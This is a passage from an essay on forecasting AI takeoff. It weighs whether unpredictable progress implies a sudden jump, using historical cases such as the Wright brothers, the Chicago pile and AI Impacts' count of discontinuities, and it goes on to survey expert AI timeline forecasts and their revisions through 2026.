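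The same post discusses the long dispute between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a slightly worse AI to exist before an incredibly intelligent one. People usually describe Christiano's view as "continuous" and Yudkowsky's as "discontinuous". The post argues that they really disagree about how much future AI progress will resemble past progress, and that both views can take the form of separate steps arriving at random times, with small, frequent steps in Christiano's version and large, rare ones in Yudkowsky's.

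In this model, large, rare steps do make progress harder to forecast. If small steps arrive at random at an average of 100 a year, the yearly count typically varies by about 10, or 10%. If large steps arrive at an average of one a year, the count typically varies by about one, or 100%. The unpredictability argument reverses this inference, concluding that steps are large and rare because progress is hard to forecast. That is safe only if nothing else makes progress hard to forecast.

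### Four cases

A development can be foreseen or unforeseen, and sudden or gradual, and all four combinations occur. In this table, "sudden" means a break in the trend, and "foreseen" means that people close to the subject expected the development.

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseen** | The first Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | The strength of the best chess programs, 1984 to 2018 |
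| **Unforeseen** | High-temperature superconductors, 1986 to 1987 | Food supply keeping ahead of population after Malthus |

Before the cable, the fastest message between New York and London went by ship and took over a week. The cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. By AI Impacts' measure that was a jump of about 2,000 years for a short message, but it was no surprise to the engineers, who had been trying to lay a cable and failing. (Grace thinks that anyone watching rocket trends could plausibly have predicted the jump in speed from the first intercontinental missile too.)

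Chess programs improved at a fairly regular rate. The largest jump that AI Impacts mentions came in 2007 and equaled a bit over five years of progress at the usual rate, so someone could have predicted their improvement quite well by extending the past trend in a straight line.

Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists thought their 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a superconductor that worked at about that limit, in an unexpected kind of ceramic, and within a year others had found one that worked at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero.

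Malthus failed to foresee how much harvests would improve, yet they improved gradually, over two centuries. The argument that unpredictable progress will be sudden works only if cases like this are rare.

### How much evidence is surprise?

A weaker version of the argument holds. Jumps tend to surprise people, so if experts fail to foresee a change, that is some evidence that it was a jump. The more often experts also miss gradual changes, the weaker that evidence is.

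Imagine 1,000 great technical changes, of which 100 are jumps and 900 are gradual. Suppose that experts fail to foresee 90% of the jumps and 60% of the gradual changes. They then miss 90 jumps and 540 gradual changes, or 630 changes altogether. Of the changes they missed, the share that were jumps is

90 / (90 + 540) = 1/7, or about 14%.

Learning that experts missed a particular change raises the chance that it was a jump only slightly, from 10% to about 14%.

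In this imaginary history premise 1 is true, because the experts missed 63% of the changes. Premise 3 is false, because only 10% of the changes were jumps. Premise 2 is what fails, and the result depends heavily on how badly it fails:

| Share of gradual changes that experts miss | Chance that a missed change was a jump |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% |

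The top row is premise 2 as originally stated. To establish even a 50% chance of a jump, the defender would have to show that experts foresee nine out of ten gradual changes.

The starting figure of 10% is also an assumption. AI Impacts found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 32% of the trends it investigated, but it had chosen trends that looked likely to contain one, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound. Starting from 32%, the same surprise raises the chance to 41%, so the result depends mostly on the starting figure.

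For AI the evidence is weaker still, because the event hasn't happened, so nobody has yet failed to foresee it. Experts today disagree about the date and can't say what the decisive step will be, but that would probably be true whether a jump was coming or a gradual change that was still some years off. If the chance of such confusion is 95% before a jump and 85% before a gradual change, seeing it raises the probability of a jump from 10% to 11%.

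### Smooth in hindsight

A critic could say that this evidence is biased towards gradual change, because an analyst who searches enough archives and tries enough measures can nearly always find one that rose smoothly. Drawing the Royal Navy's hyperbola, for example, took two centuries of records, and Grace wonders whether Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the engineer behind the *Great Eastern*, was aware of the trend. A smooth trend gives no warning if nobody is following it. European ships had been improving for centuries before Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, but that gave the Aztecs no warning.

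The critic is right that continuous progress doesn't guarantee that people had notice. This matters for governments and the public, who mostly see AI systems when companies release them. But the objection also weakens the unpredictability argument, because if smooth progress regularly surprises people, surprise is poor evidence of a jump. In the calculation above, someone who accepts the objection should raise the 60% to perhaps 80%, which lowers the chance of a jump from 14% to 11%.

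Developers are better placed than the Aztecs because they own the records and can look at the curve while it is still rising. They still have to choose the right measure in advance, which is much harder than choosing it afterwards. The Atlantic cable of 1858 made short messages enormously faster, but a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. A merchant who recorded how long it took to send long reports would have seen no change that year.

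### What not knowing does support

Uncertainty about a singularity is a reason to forecast a wide range of speeds, as well as a wide range of dates. That range should include some probability of a very fast takeoff, but uncertainty alone is not a reason to favor one.

Suppose one forecaster is confident that takeoff will be gradual and gives a 2% chance that it lasts less than a month, while another is confident that it will be a jump and gives that outcome an 80% chance. If both learn that their methods are less reliable than they had thought, the first should raise the 2% and the second should lower the 80%. People who say "we can't predict this, so expect it to be sudden" make only the upward correction.

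People who model takeoff are fairly open about how little evidence they have. According to a note added to AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* in December 2025, the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's best guess is that extending measured trends has a better historical record than intuition alone, though its members' own views rest only partly on their models. It seems sensible to centre a forecast on the trend and, because so little is known, to leave wide margins on both the slow and fast sides.

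Someone who gives only a 5% chance to a transition lasting less than a week may still want to prepare for it first, because the stakes are high and it would leave no time to prepare later.

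## How well insiders have foreseen their own breakthroughs

The unpredictability argument starts from the historical claim that the people closest to a great technical change usually do not see it coming. Writers who make this claim tend to use the same few stories about the invention of the aeroplane and the release of nuclear energy. Most of these stories are true, but they usually include what the inventor thought several years before the event and leave out what the same person thought in the last few weeks before it.

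### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

In 1901, by his own account, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. At a banquet in France in November 1908, Wilbur joked that he had distrusted himself as a prophet ever since.

This is a speaker's recollection from seven years later, and there are other versions. In a legal deposition in 1912, Wilbur remembered predicting that men would fly some day but not within the brothers' lifetime. In the authorised biography of 1943, he says a thousand years. He was gloomy in all the versions, with good reason, because the brothers' 1901 glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from the standard tables.

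In the autumn of 1901 the Wright brothers built a small wind tunnel, tested well over a hundred model wings and worked out their own figures for lift and drag. Their 1902 glider flew well. On 14 December 1903 their first attempt with an engine ended in a stall and some minor damage, but Wilbur wrote home that there was "now no question of final success". They flew on 17 December.

Wilbur's 1901 estimate was wrong by a factor of about twenty, but his confidence in 1903 was justified. Outsiders were much further off. In October 1903 a New York Times editorial writer guessed that mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years to build a working flying machine.

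### Moonshine, and ten per cent

Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method physicists then used to split nuclei, which was to fire charged particles at them. Nuclei repel such particles, so nearly all of them miss, and the experimenter uses far more energy than the few hits release.

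Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, read about the speech in The Times and disliked its certainty. By his later account, he was crossing a street when he saw a way round the problem. Neutrons carry no charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If an element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two could release four, then eight, and the reaction would keep itself going. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only the year before, in Rutherford's laboratory. Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, and in 1936 he assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

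Rutherford may have been less sure in private. The historian John Jenkin points out that Rutherford told Maurice Hankey, a senior British official, to keep an eye on the research because it might one day matter for defence.

Szilard didn't know which element would work, and he spent years on the wrong ones. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty suggesting that it withdraw the patent. That same week in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann finished a paper reporting that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. They had discovered nuclear fission. Szilard heard the news in January and cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

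Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split it, but they mistook the products for new elements heavier than uranium. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but few physicists took the idea seriously. Fermi did not learn of fission until more than four years after his team's experiments. He had received his Nobel Prize, partly for the supposed new elements, less than two weeks before Hahn and Strassmann sent off their paper.

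In early 1939, Enrico Fermi still doubted that nuclear fission would lead to a chain reaction. According to Leo Szilard, he called it a "remote possibility". The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Fermi started the first man-made chain reaction less than four years later.

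Events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so Fermi's 10% estimate for a chain reaction was not necessarily the blunder it is often retold as. He and Szilard disagreed mostly about how to act. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

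### The last weeks before the pile and the bomb

By late 1942 Fermi's team was stacking graphite blocks and lumps of uranium under the stands of a football field in Chicago, and he could predict quite closely when this "pile" would sustain a chain reaction.

Suppose each neutron in the pile leads on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation. If *k* is below 1, any reaction dies out, but uranium gives off a few stray neutrons all the time, and each of them starts a family of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … neutrons. The sum is

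1 / (1 − *k*).

If each neutron in the pile leads to *k* new ones on average, a neutron and its descendants form a family of 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. When *k* reaches 1, the family grows without limit. A team that watched only the neutron count would see it rise slowly for weeks and then shoot up. But one divided by the count is proportional to 1 − *k*, which falls fairly steadily to zero as the pile grows. If this reciprocal is 0.3 after a certain number of layers and drops by 0.1 with every ten more, the pile will go critical in about thirty more layers.

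Fermi's team measured the neutrons as the pile went up, plotted a quantity of this kind and extended the line, which reached zero at about the 56th layer. Herbert Anderson's crew laid the 57th on the night of 1 December, and Anderson later admitted that he had been tempted to pull out the control rods and start the reaction himself. The next day Fermi had a colleague pull out the last rod step by step. Each time, Fermi calculated on a slide rule where the count would level off, and he was about right. At 3:25 in the afternoon the count kept rising instead of levelling off.

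The organisers of the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, had a good idea of when it would happen but were much less sure what the bomb would do. They had chosen the morning of 16 July 1945 in advance, and bad weather delayed the test by only about an hour and a half. The scientists ran a betting pool on the size of the explosion in tons of TNT. Norman Ramsey bet on zero, Robert Oppenheimer on 300 and Edward Teller on 45,000. Isidor Rabi won with 18,000, reportedly because he arrived late and it was one of the few numbers left. Later estimates put the explosion at a little above 20,000 tons.

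The spread somewhat exaggerates the developers' ignorance, since players in a pool have to choose different numbers and some of the low bets may have been gallows humour. Still, although they knew the date and the trigger almost perfectly, their guesses about the ability varied by a factor of 150, even without the bet on zero.

### Why the good stories mislead

In these cases, insiders forecast badly several years ahead but well in the last months, because by then they had a reliable way to measure how far they still had to go. The Wrights had their own lift figures by 1902, and the Chicago team had a plotted line that fell toward zero as the pile neared a self-sustaining chain reaction.

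Fission itself is the exception. Nobody was trying to split uranium in 1934 or 1938, so nobody was measuring how close they were. This suggests that whether AI developers foresee the decisive system depends on how it arises. If they enlarge a known method towards a known goal, they may be able to measure their progress, as Fermi could at Chicago. They will miss the breakthrough if it comes from an experiment whose outcome they don't recognise, as he missed fission at Rome. Vinge's researchers, who protest that they were only tweaking parameters, are closer to the second case.

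The stories are also a biased sample. Suppose 100 ambitious projects each have a leading expert who gives the project a 10% chance of working. If the experts are perfectly calibrated, ten projects succeed. A writer who looks up what the experts said about those ten will find that every one of them thought the project would probably fail, and could conclude that experts are bad at foreseeing breakthroughs. That conclusion leaves out the other ninety projects, which failed as the experts expected.

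Defenders of the premise also tend to leave out insiders who made the opposite mistake and predicted breakthroughs too early. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades, but there are still no fusion power stations. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

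A fair test of the premise requires forecasts that people wrote down before anyone knew the result. Such forecasts about AI have existed in large numbers since 2016.

### What researchers and panels expected of AI

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answer gave even odds by about 2061. They asked others when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the combined answer gave even odds by about 2138.

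An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be later. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Respondents in the occupations group first gave dates for four specific jobs, and then for a job they thought machines would take over especially late. They probably then felt they had to put "all occupations" even later than that job. A group whose answer moves by 77 years with the wording does not have a firm forecast. Grace's team found a similar gap when it surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, who gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

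Researchers were better at forecasting narrow abilities in the near future. The scorecard in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists six milestones that arrived later than they expected and six that arrived earlier, and most of the misses were small. As in the older cases, people forecast better when they were a few years from a well-defined goal.

The best-known forecast of the early 2020s was based on computation rather than surveys. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI and how fast the supply was growing. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that she correctly expected progress to come mainly from more computation. But her forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late.

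This type of forecast is very sensitive to how fast the supply of computation grows. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times more computation than today's systems, after allowing for better methods. Reaching that takes 30 years if the supply grows 2.5 times a year, but 12 if it grows tenfold. A forecaster who understands exactly how the field advances can still be wrong by nearly two decades if funding grows faster than expected.

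Most other forecasts have also moved earlier, as Metaculus's did. Superforecasters, who have the best records in forecasting tournaments, were very cautious at first. In a tournament analysed in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, and a 20.5% chance that he would by 2050.

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to the superforecasters, AI experts and members of the public on its regular panel. The question's demanding definition required a commercially available system that beats the top tenth of professionals at almost all of their non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as they do. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before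 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. Together these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047, so they had roughly doubled their odds since the tournament.

The panel also made a forecast that nearly came true while the survey was open. The survey asked how long AI's coding time horizon would be, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. When it opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and experts expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

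### Eighteen months, scored

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reviewed his own and other people's forecasts of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it.

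| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
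| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's, so the typical panellist missed by more. But he now suspects that his median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, is too high.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low scores. On a test where progress is roughly exponential, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but the first step looks negligible.

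Low benchmark scores can rise quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI system can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. ARC Prize also verified a score of 100% for Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Going from 1% to 79% takes between six and seven doublings, or one about every five or six weeks. At a constant doubling rate, the score would still have been only about 9% halfway through that period.

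Mathematics surprised people most. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The median answer was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report from the forecasting panel Todd had joined that August, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040.

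In September 2026, according to Todd, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. If so, the researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

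Todd chose which forecasts to score, and they covered only eighteen months, when progress happened to be fast. In a slow period, the cautious forecasters would have done best. In Todd's judgement, he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now, so they didn't underestimate everything.

### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months, so it is easy to see when developments surprised it. It published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that in December 2025 the group's new model put superintelligence in 2034, because progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier. In August its members wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly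 changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

Less than three months later they revised their whole schedule. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that AI alone must be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

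One of their revised forecasts is for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. Now all the authors thought 2027 likely, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

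The authors checked the new date with several simpler methods. One extends the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, in a straight line and gives July or September 2027. Another extends staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work and gives mid-2028. The agreement supports the date less than it seems to, because most of the methods rely on the same few months of evidence about the same few companies. The authors also tried to work out why their earlier model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

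They were surprised by something that was already happening. They had to guess how fast work was going inside a company whose most important data they could not see. They still cannot see it because Anthropic redacted the key evidence from METR's report, according to Mother Jones. Two weeks later, OpenAI published richer data about itself and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. So the November revision could itself turn out to be an overreaction.

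Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought that forecasters should have shortened their timelines months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly how fast they were progressing internally and people had not believed them. He also worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He put the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving that year somewhat below 50%.

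The forecasting group Sentinel asked its forecasters when AI would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no deliberate slowdown and no catastrophe. Their medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. In mid-November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

The AI Futures Project's estimate of 2027 falls inside Vinge's window, Sentinel's 2031 is just outside it, and the expert panel's 2050 is far outside. Part of the gap comes from the questions. The panel's question was about a commercial product that most of its members would recognise as AGI, and it allowed for slowdowns, while Sentinel and the AI Futures Project excluded deliberate ones. The panel also answered in the spring. But the wording alone can't explain a gap of about twenty years between groups that follow the field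 closely.

### Were the developers surprised?

The conference authors who expected a Millennium problem to remain unsolved until 2054 are insiders to the field, but most of them do not build the largest systems. The best public evidence on those who do is Todd's comparison of company leaders with everyone else. For the most part, only the leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. By Todd's rule of thumb, what the leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

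This is very different from Vinge's scene. The people running the companies expected faster progress than outsiders did, and most of the progress they expected happened. They knew which systems were already in training and how much computing power they had ordered. This private knowledge helped but was not essential. *AI 2027* was written outside the companies, and its writers estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the speed in their scenario. Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts.

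The leaders' success may have a less flattering explanation. An executive raising money for powerful AI has an incentive to say it is coming soon whatever the evidence, and will appear to have foreseen it if progress speeds up. Outsiders knew about this incentive and discounted the forecasts, which was reasonable but turned out to be a mistake. Rutherford's case shows that public statements can also understate what an insider believes.

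Other enthusiasts forecast less well. *2025 in AI predictions*, a scored list of such forecasts, includes an offer by the programmer Victor Taelin to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025. By AGI he meant a program that could prove theorems as competently as he could, and the list marks the prediction false. In the same list, the AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. That was false too, but if Todd is right about Navier–Stokes, the first solution came only about nine months after McLau's deadline.

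Todd's scoring covers what AI can do and how much companies earn from it. Developers have a worse record of predicting how their systems will affect the rest of the world. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked part-time at Google, predicted that radiologists would stop reading scans within about five years. Ten years later there were still plenty of radiologists, and Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation.

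Hinton had been broadly right about the technology. He thought that about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans now had federal approval. But when AI made scans quicker and cheaper to read, hospitals did more of them. He had also misunderstood the job, basing his idea of a radiologist on a former student who did not particularly like people and had chosen work that consisted entirely of interpreting scans.

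## Whether progress in technology jumps, and whether AI would

Experts' failure to foresee a change is only weak evidence of a jump, so a forecast for AI depends mainly on how often technologies jump. Researchers have tried to count past jumps, and their counts give a starting estimate for any new technology. Anyone who expects AI to jump has to explain why it differs from other technologies.

### Ten large jumps

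AI Impacts began its count in 2015 and published most of the results in April 2020. Its researchers gathered possible jumps from their own knowledge and online searches, and offered the public rewards for suggestions. For each case, they chose measures that might show a jump, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day, and looked for old records. They expressed the size of any jump as the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

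This gave them 38 trends (37 by another of Grace's counts) in about 21 areas of technology. They found 63 events that put some trend at least ten years ahead of where past progress would have taken it. In 48 of these, the departure meant little because the earlier record was too short, patchy or noisy. Five events were clear jumps of ten to a hundred years, and ten were clear jumps of more than a hundred. Some of the ten affected several measures, but the table gives only one measure per event, with sizes from AI Impacts.

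| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
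| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

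Some of these jumps depended more on an unusual motive than on new knowledge. The Paris Gun shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, but its shells were small, its barrel wore out quickly and it could only hit something the size of a city. The German army used it because it wanted to frighten Parisians. Engineers could perhaps have built such a gun years earlier if anyone had wanted one.

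Four of the ten events set records for crossing the Atlantic. Single features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, counting the unclear ones, while all other measures averaged 0.7. Famous inventions often produced no jump. For example, American deaths from syphilis were already falling fast when penicillin arrived, and they did not depart from that trend by as much as ten years' progress.

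AI Impacts looked at only two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and neither jumped ahead by ten years of progress at its earlier rate. In image recognition, a neural network called AlexNet famously won a 2012 competition. This case is weak evidence because there were only two years of earlier results to compare AlexNet with.

On average, a trend had one large, clear jump per thousand years, or about a 1% chance of one in any decade. But these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

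The jumps also tended to be followed by faster progress. Fifteen of the trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in fourteen of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace described this as a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, developers who see one jump in AI should not assume that progress will return to its old rate.

### The bomb, the ceramic and the missile

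Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the highest rating rose from roughly 0.5 to 2. In 1945, the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500.

The size of this jump depends on how one extends the old trend. If explosives improve fourfold every thousand years, then after *t* years they have improved by a factor of 4^(*t*/1000). The bomb was 2,250 times better than the best earlier explosive, and

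4^(*t*/1000) = 2,250 gives *t* ≈ 5,600 years.

AI Impacts' own fit gives about 7,000 years for the jump, while a straight line rising by 1.5 every thousand years would take about three million. Analysts can disagree about the figure, but no reasonable extrapolation makes the jump small.

Grace lists several things that set the bomb apart. It used a source of energy that nobody had used before. By the time physicists realised it was possible, it was already worth an enormous effort, and the American government then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so it cannot be very small.

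Scarcity probably mattered too. Enriched uranium was so hard to make that the builders had little reason to use it on a weak first version. The first laser, by contrast, was of little practical use, even though lasers also had a huge physical advantage over older lights. Its builders could make a poor one and then improve it.

Even the atomic bomb did not jump on every measure. Nuclear explosions were not clearly cheaper than TNT explosions of the same size, though the data are poor. Its developers were not surprised by this enormous jump, since they had scheduled the test.

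Superconductors surprised insiders much more. The first one, mercury in 1911, worked only within 4.2 degrees of absolute zero, and the record then rose by about 0.41 degrees a year. The unexpected ceramic of 1986 was only about 26 years ahead of that trend. But a year later, a related ceramic of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen raised the record by nearly 60 degrees, or about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

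The largest jump therefore came a year after the most surprising discovery. Physicists who took the 1986 result seriously had some warning that the limit in the 1957 theory no longer held, but not of how far the record would rise. Afterwards the record rose by about 5.7 degrees a year, fourteen times as fast as before.

The intercontinental missile was easier to foresee. The Soviet R-7 flew successfully in August 1957. Missiles of its kind travelled at around 11,000 miles an hour and could deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York in about 24 minutes, down from a previous best of about 14 hours.

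A ballistic missile gets a push at the start and then coasts, like a thrown ball, so it can go far only if it goes fast. Ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth. A missile launched at 45 degrees, the angle that needs the least speed, lands at a distance

*R* = *v*² / *g*,

where *v* is its launch speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its average speed over the ground is *v*/√2, or √(*gR*/2). The narrowest crossing of the Atlantic is about 1,600 miles, and putting that in for *R* gives roughly 7,000 knots. The record for carrying a military load across the ocean was then 288 knots.

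So the first ballistic missile to cross the Atlantic had to beat the record by a factor of more than twenty, however gradually rockets had improved. An engineer could have calculated this years before. To guess the date, the engineer would also have needed to follow the speed of rockets, which was rising faster than that of aircraft. Someone who followed only the Atlantic record would have had no warning.

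### Fifty technologies from a list

AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps, so its figures cannot show how common they are. To correct for this, Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had helped with its research on ships, took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably did not have jumps in mind. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and made a quick judgement.

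He decided that 19 of the 50 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the list. He then guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test for a large, clear jump. That is four technologies out of 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%.

We can roughly check his guess of a third because AI Impacts had already studied eight of his 50 technologies. Sempere thought seven of the eight had plausibly had a big jump, and AI Impacts had found large, clear jumps in three. Three sevenths of 12 is about five, or 10% of the list. With numbers this small, one more or one fewer jump would change the answer a lot.

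Among technologies that did jump, he estimated the chance of a big jump at about 1% a year, because the first one came on average 88 years after the technology began (or after 1750, for older technologies). Multiplying this by the 10% chance that a technology is the kind that jumps gives 0.1% a year. AI Impacts' average is also 0.1% a year, although the two used different methods and the close match is partly luck.

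For AI he raised the figures to about a 30% chance of a large, clear jump at some point, with perhaps a 2% chance each year if AI is a technology that jumps. Together these give a chance of between 5% and 6% over ten years. He admitted that he had no principled way of making the adjustment. He made it partly because he thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might itself have been a jump. Others replied that GPT-3 had continued a known trend with more money behind it. He noted that the figures might hold only while humans do the research.

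Both counts concern whether one particular measure will jump. AI has many abilities that matter, and a jump in any of them could surprise its developers. If 20 independent abilities each had a 1% chance of jumping in a given decade, the chance of at least one jump would be about 18%. Real abilities tend to improve together, which would lower this figure.

### Reasons to expect a jump at AGI

Grace (2018) started a list of arguments that AI would be an exception, because she thought years of debate had changed few minds. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, she wrote that she did not find any of the arguments "that compelling yet", but she suspected she was missing something, because so many people who had thought about the question disagreed with her. AI Impacts published the list with a reply to each argument.

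One argument for a sudden jump is that AI is missing a single idea. If the idea behind intelligence is simple, researchers might find it in one step, and because the idea is so valuable, that step would be a huge advance. Evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly, which might mean the idea is simple. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and jumps were still rare. If researchers already have the idea and lack only enough computers to run it, they should see gradual progress as they add computers.

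I think the argument was stronger in Vinge's day, when systems without the idea were nearly useless. AI systems now write software and prove theorems, so a new idea would be added to something that already works. It could still be a big step, but it would start from a much higher level of ability.

A second argument is that AI might improve smoothly until it crosses a threshold and suddenly becomes worth a great deal of money, or able to take over the world. Planes similarly improved gradually before they could cross the Atlantic.

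AI Impacts answers with a hypothetical example in which guns fire at 100 metres a second and one that fired at 500 would be a hundred times more useful. Manufacturers would then pay almost a hundred times as much to make one. The speed of guns would jump, but the price would too, so value for money would hardly jump. The atomic bomb fits this pattern, since it was far more powerful than TNT but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power.

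But the gunmakers in this example know that the valuable speed is 500. AI developers mostly don't know where their thresholds are, so they can't spend the right amount to reach one early. The reply is good for abilities customers are already asking for, such as better programming, but weaker for ones nobody has thought to measure.

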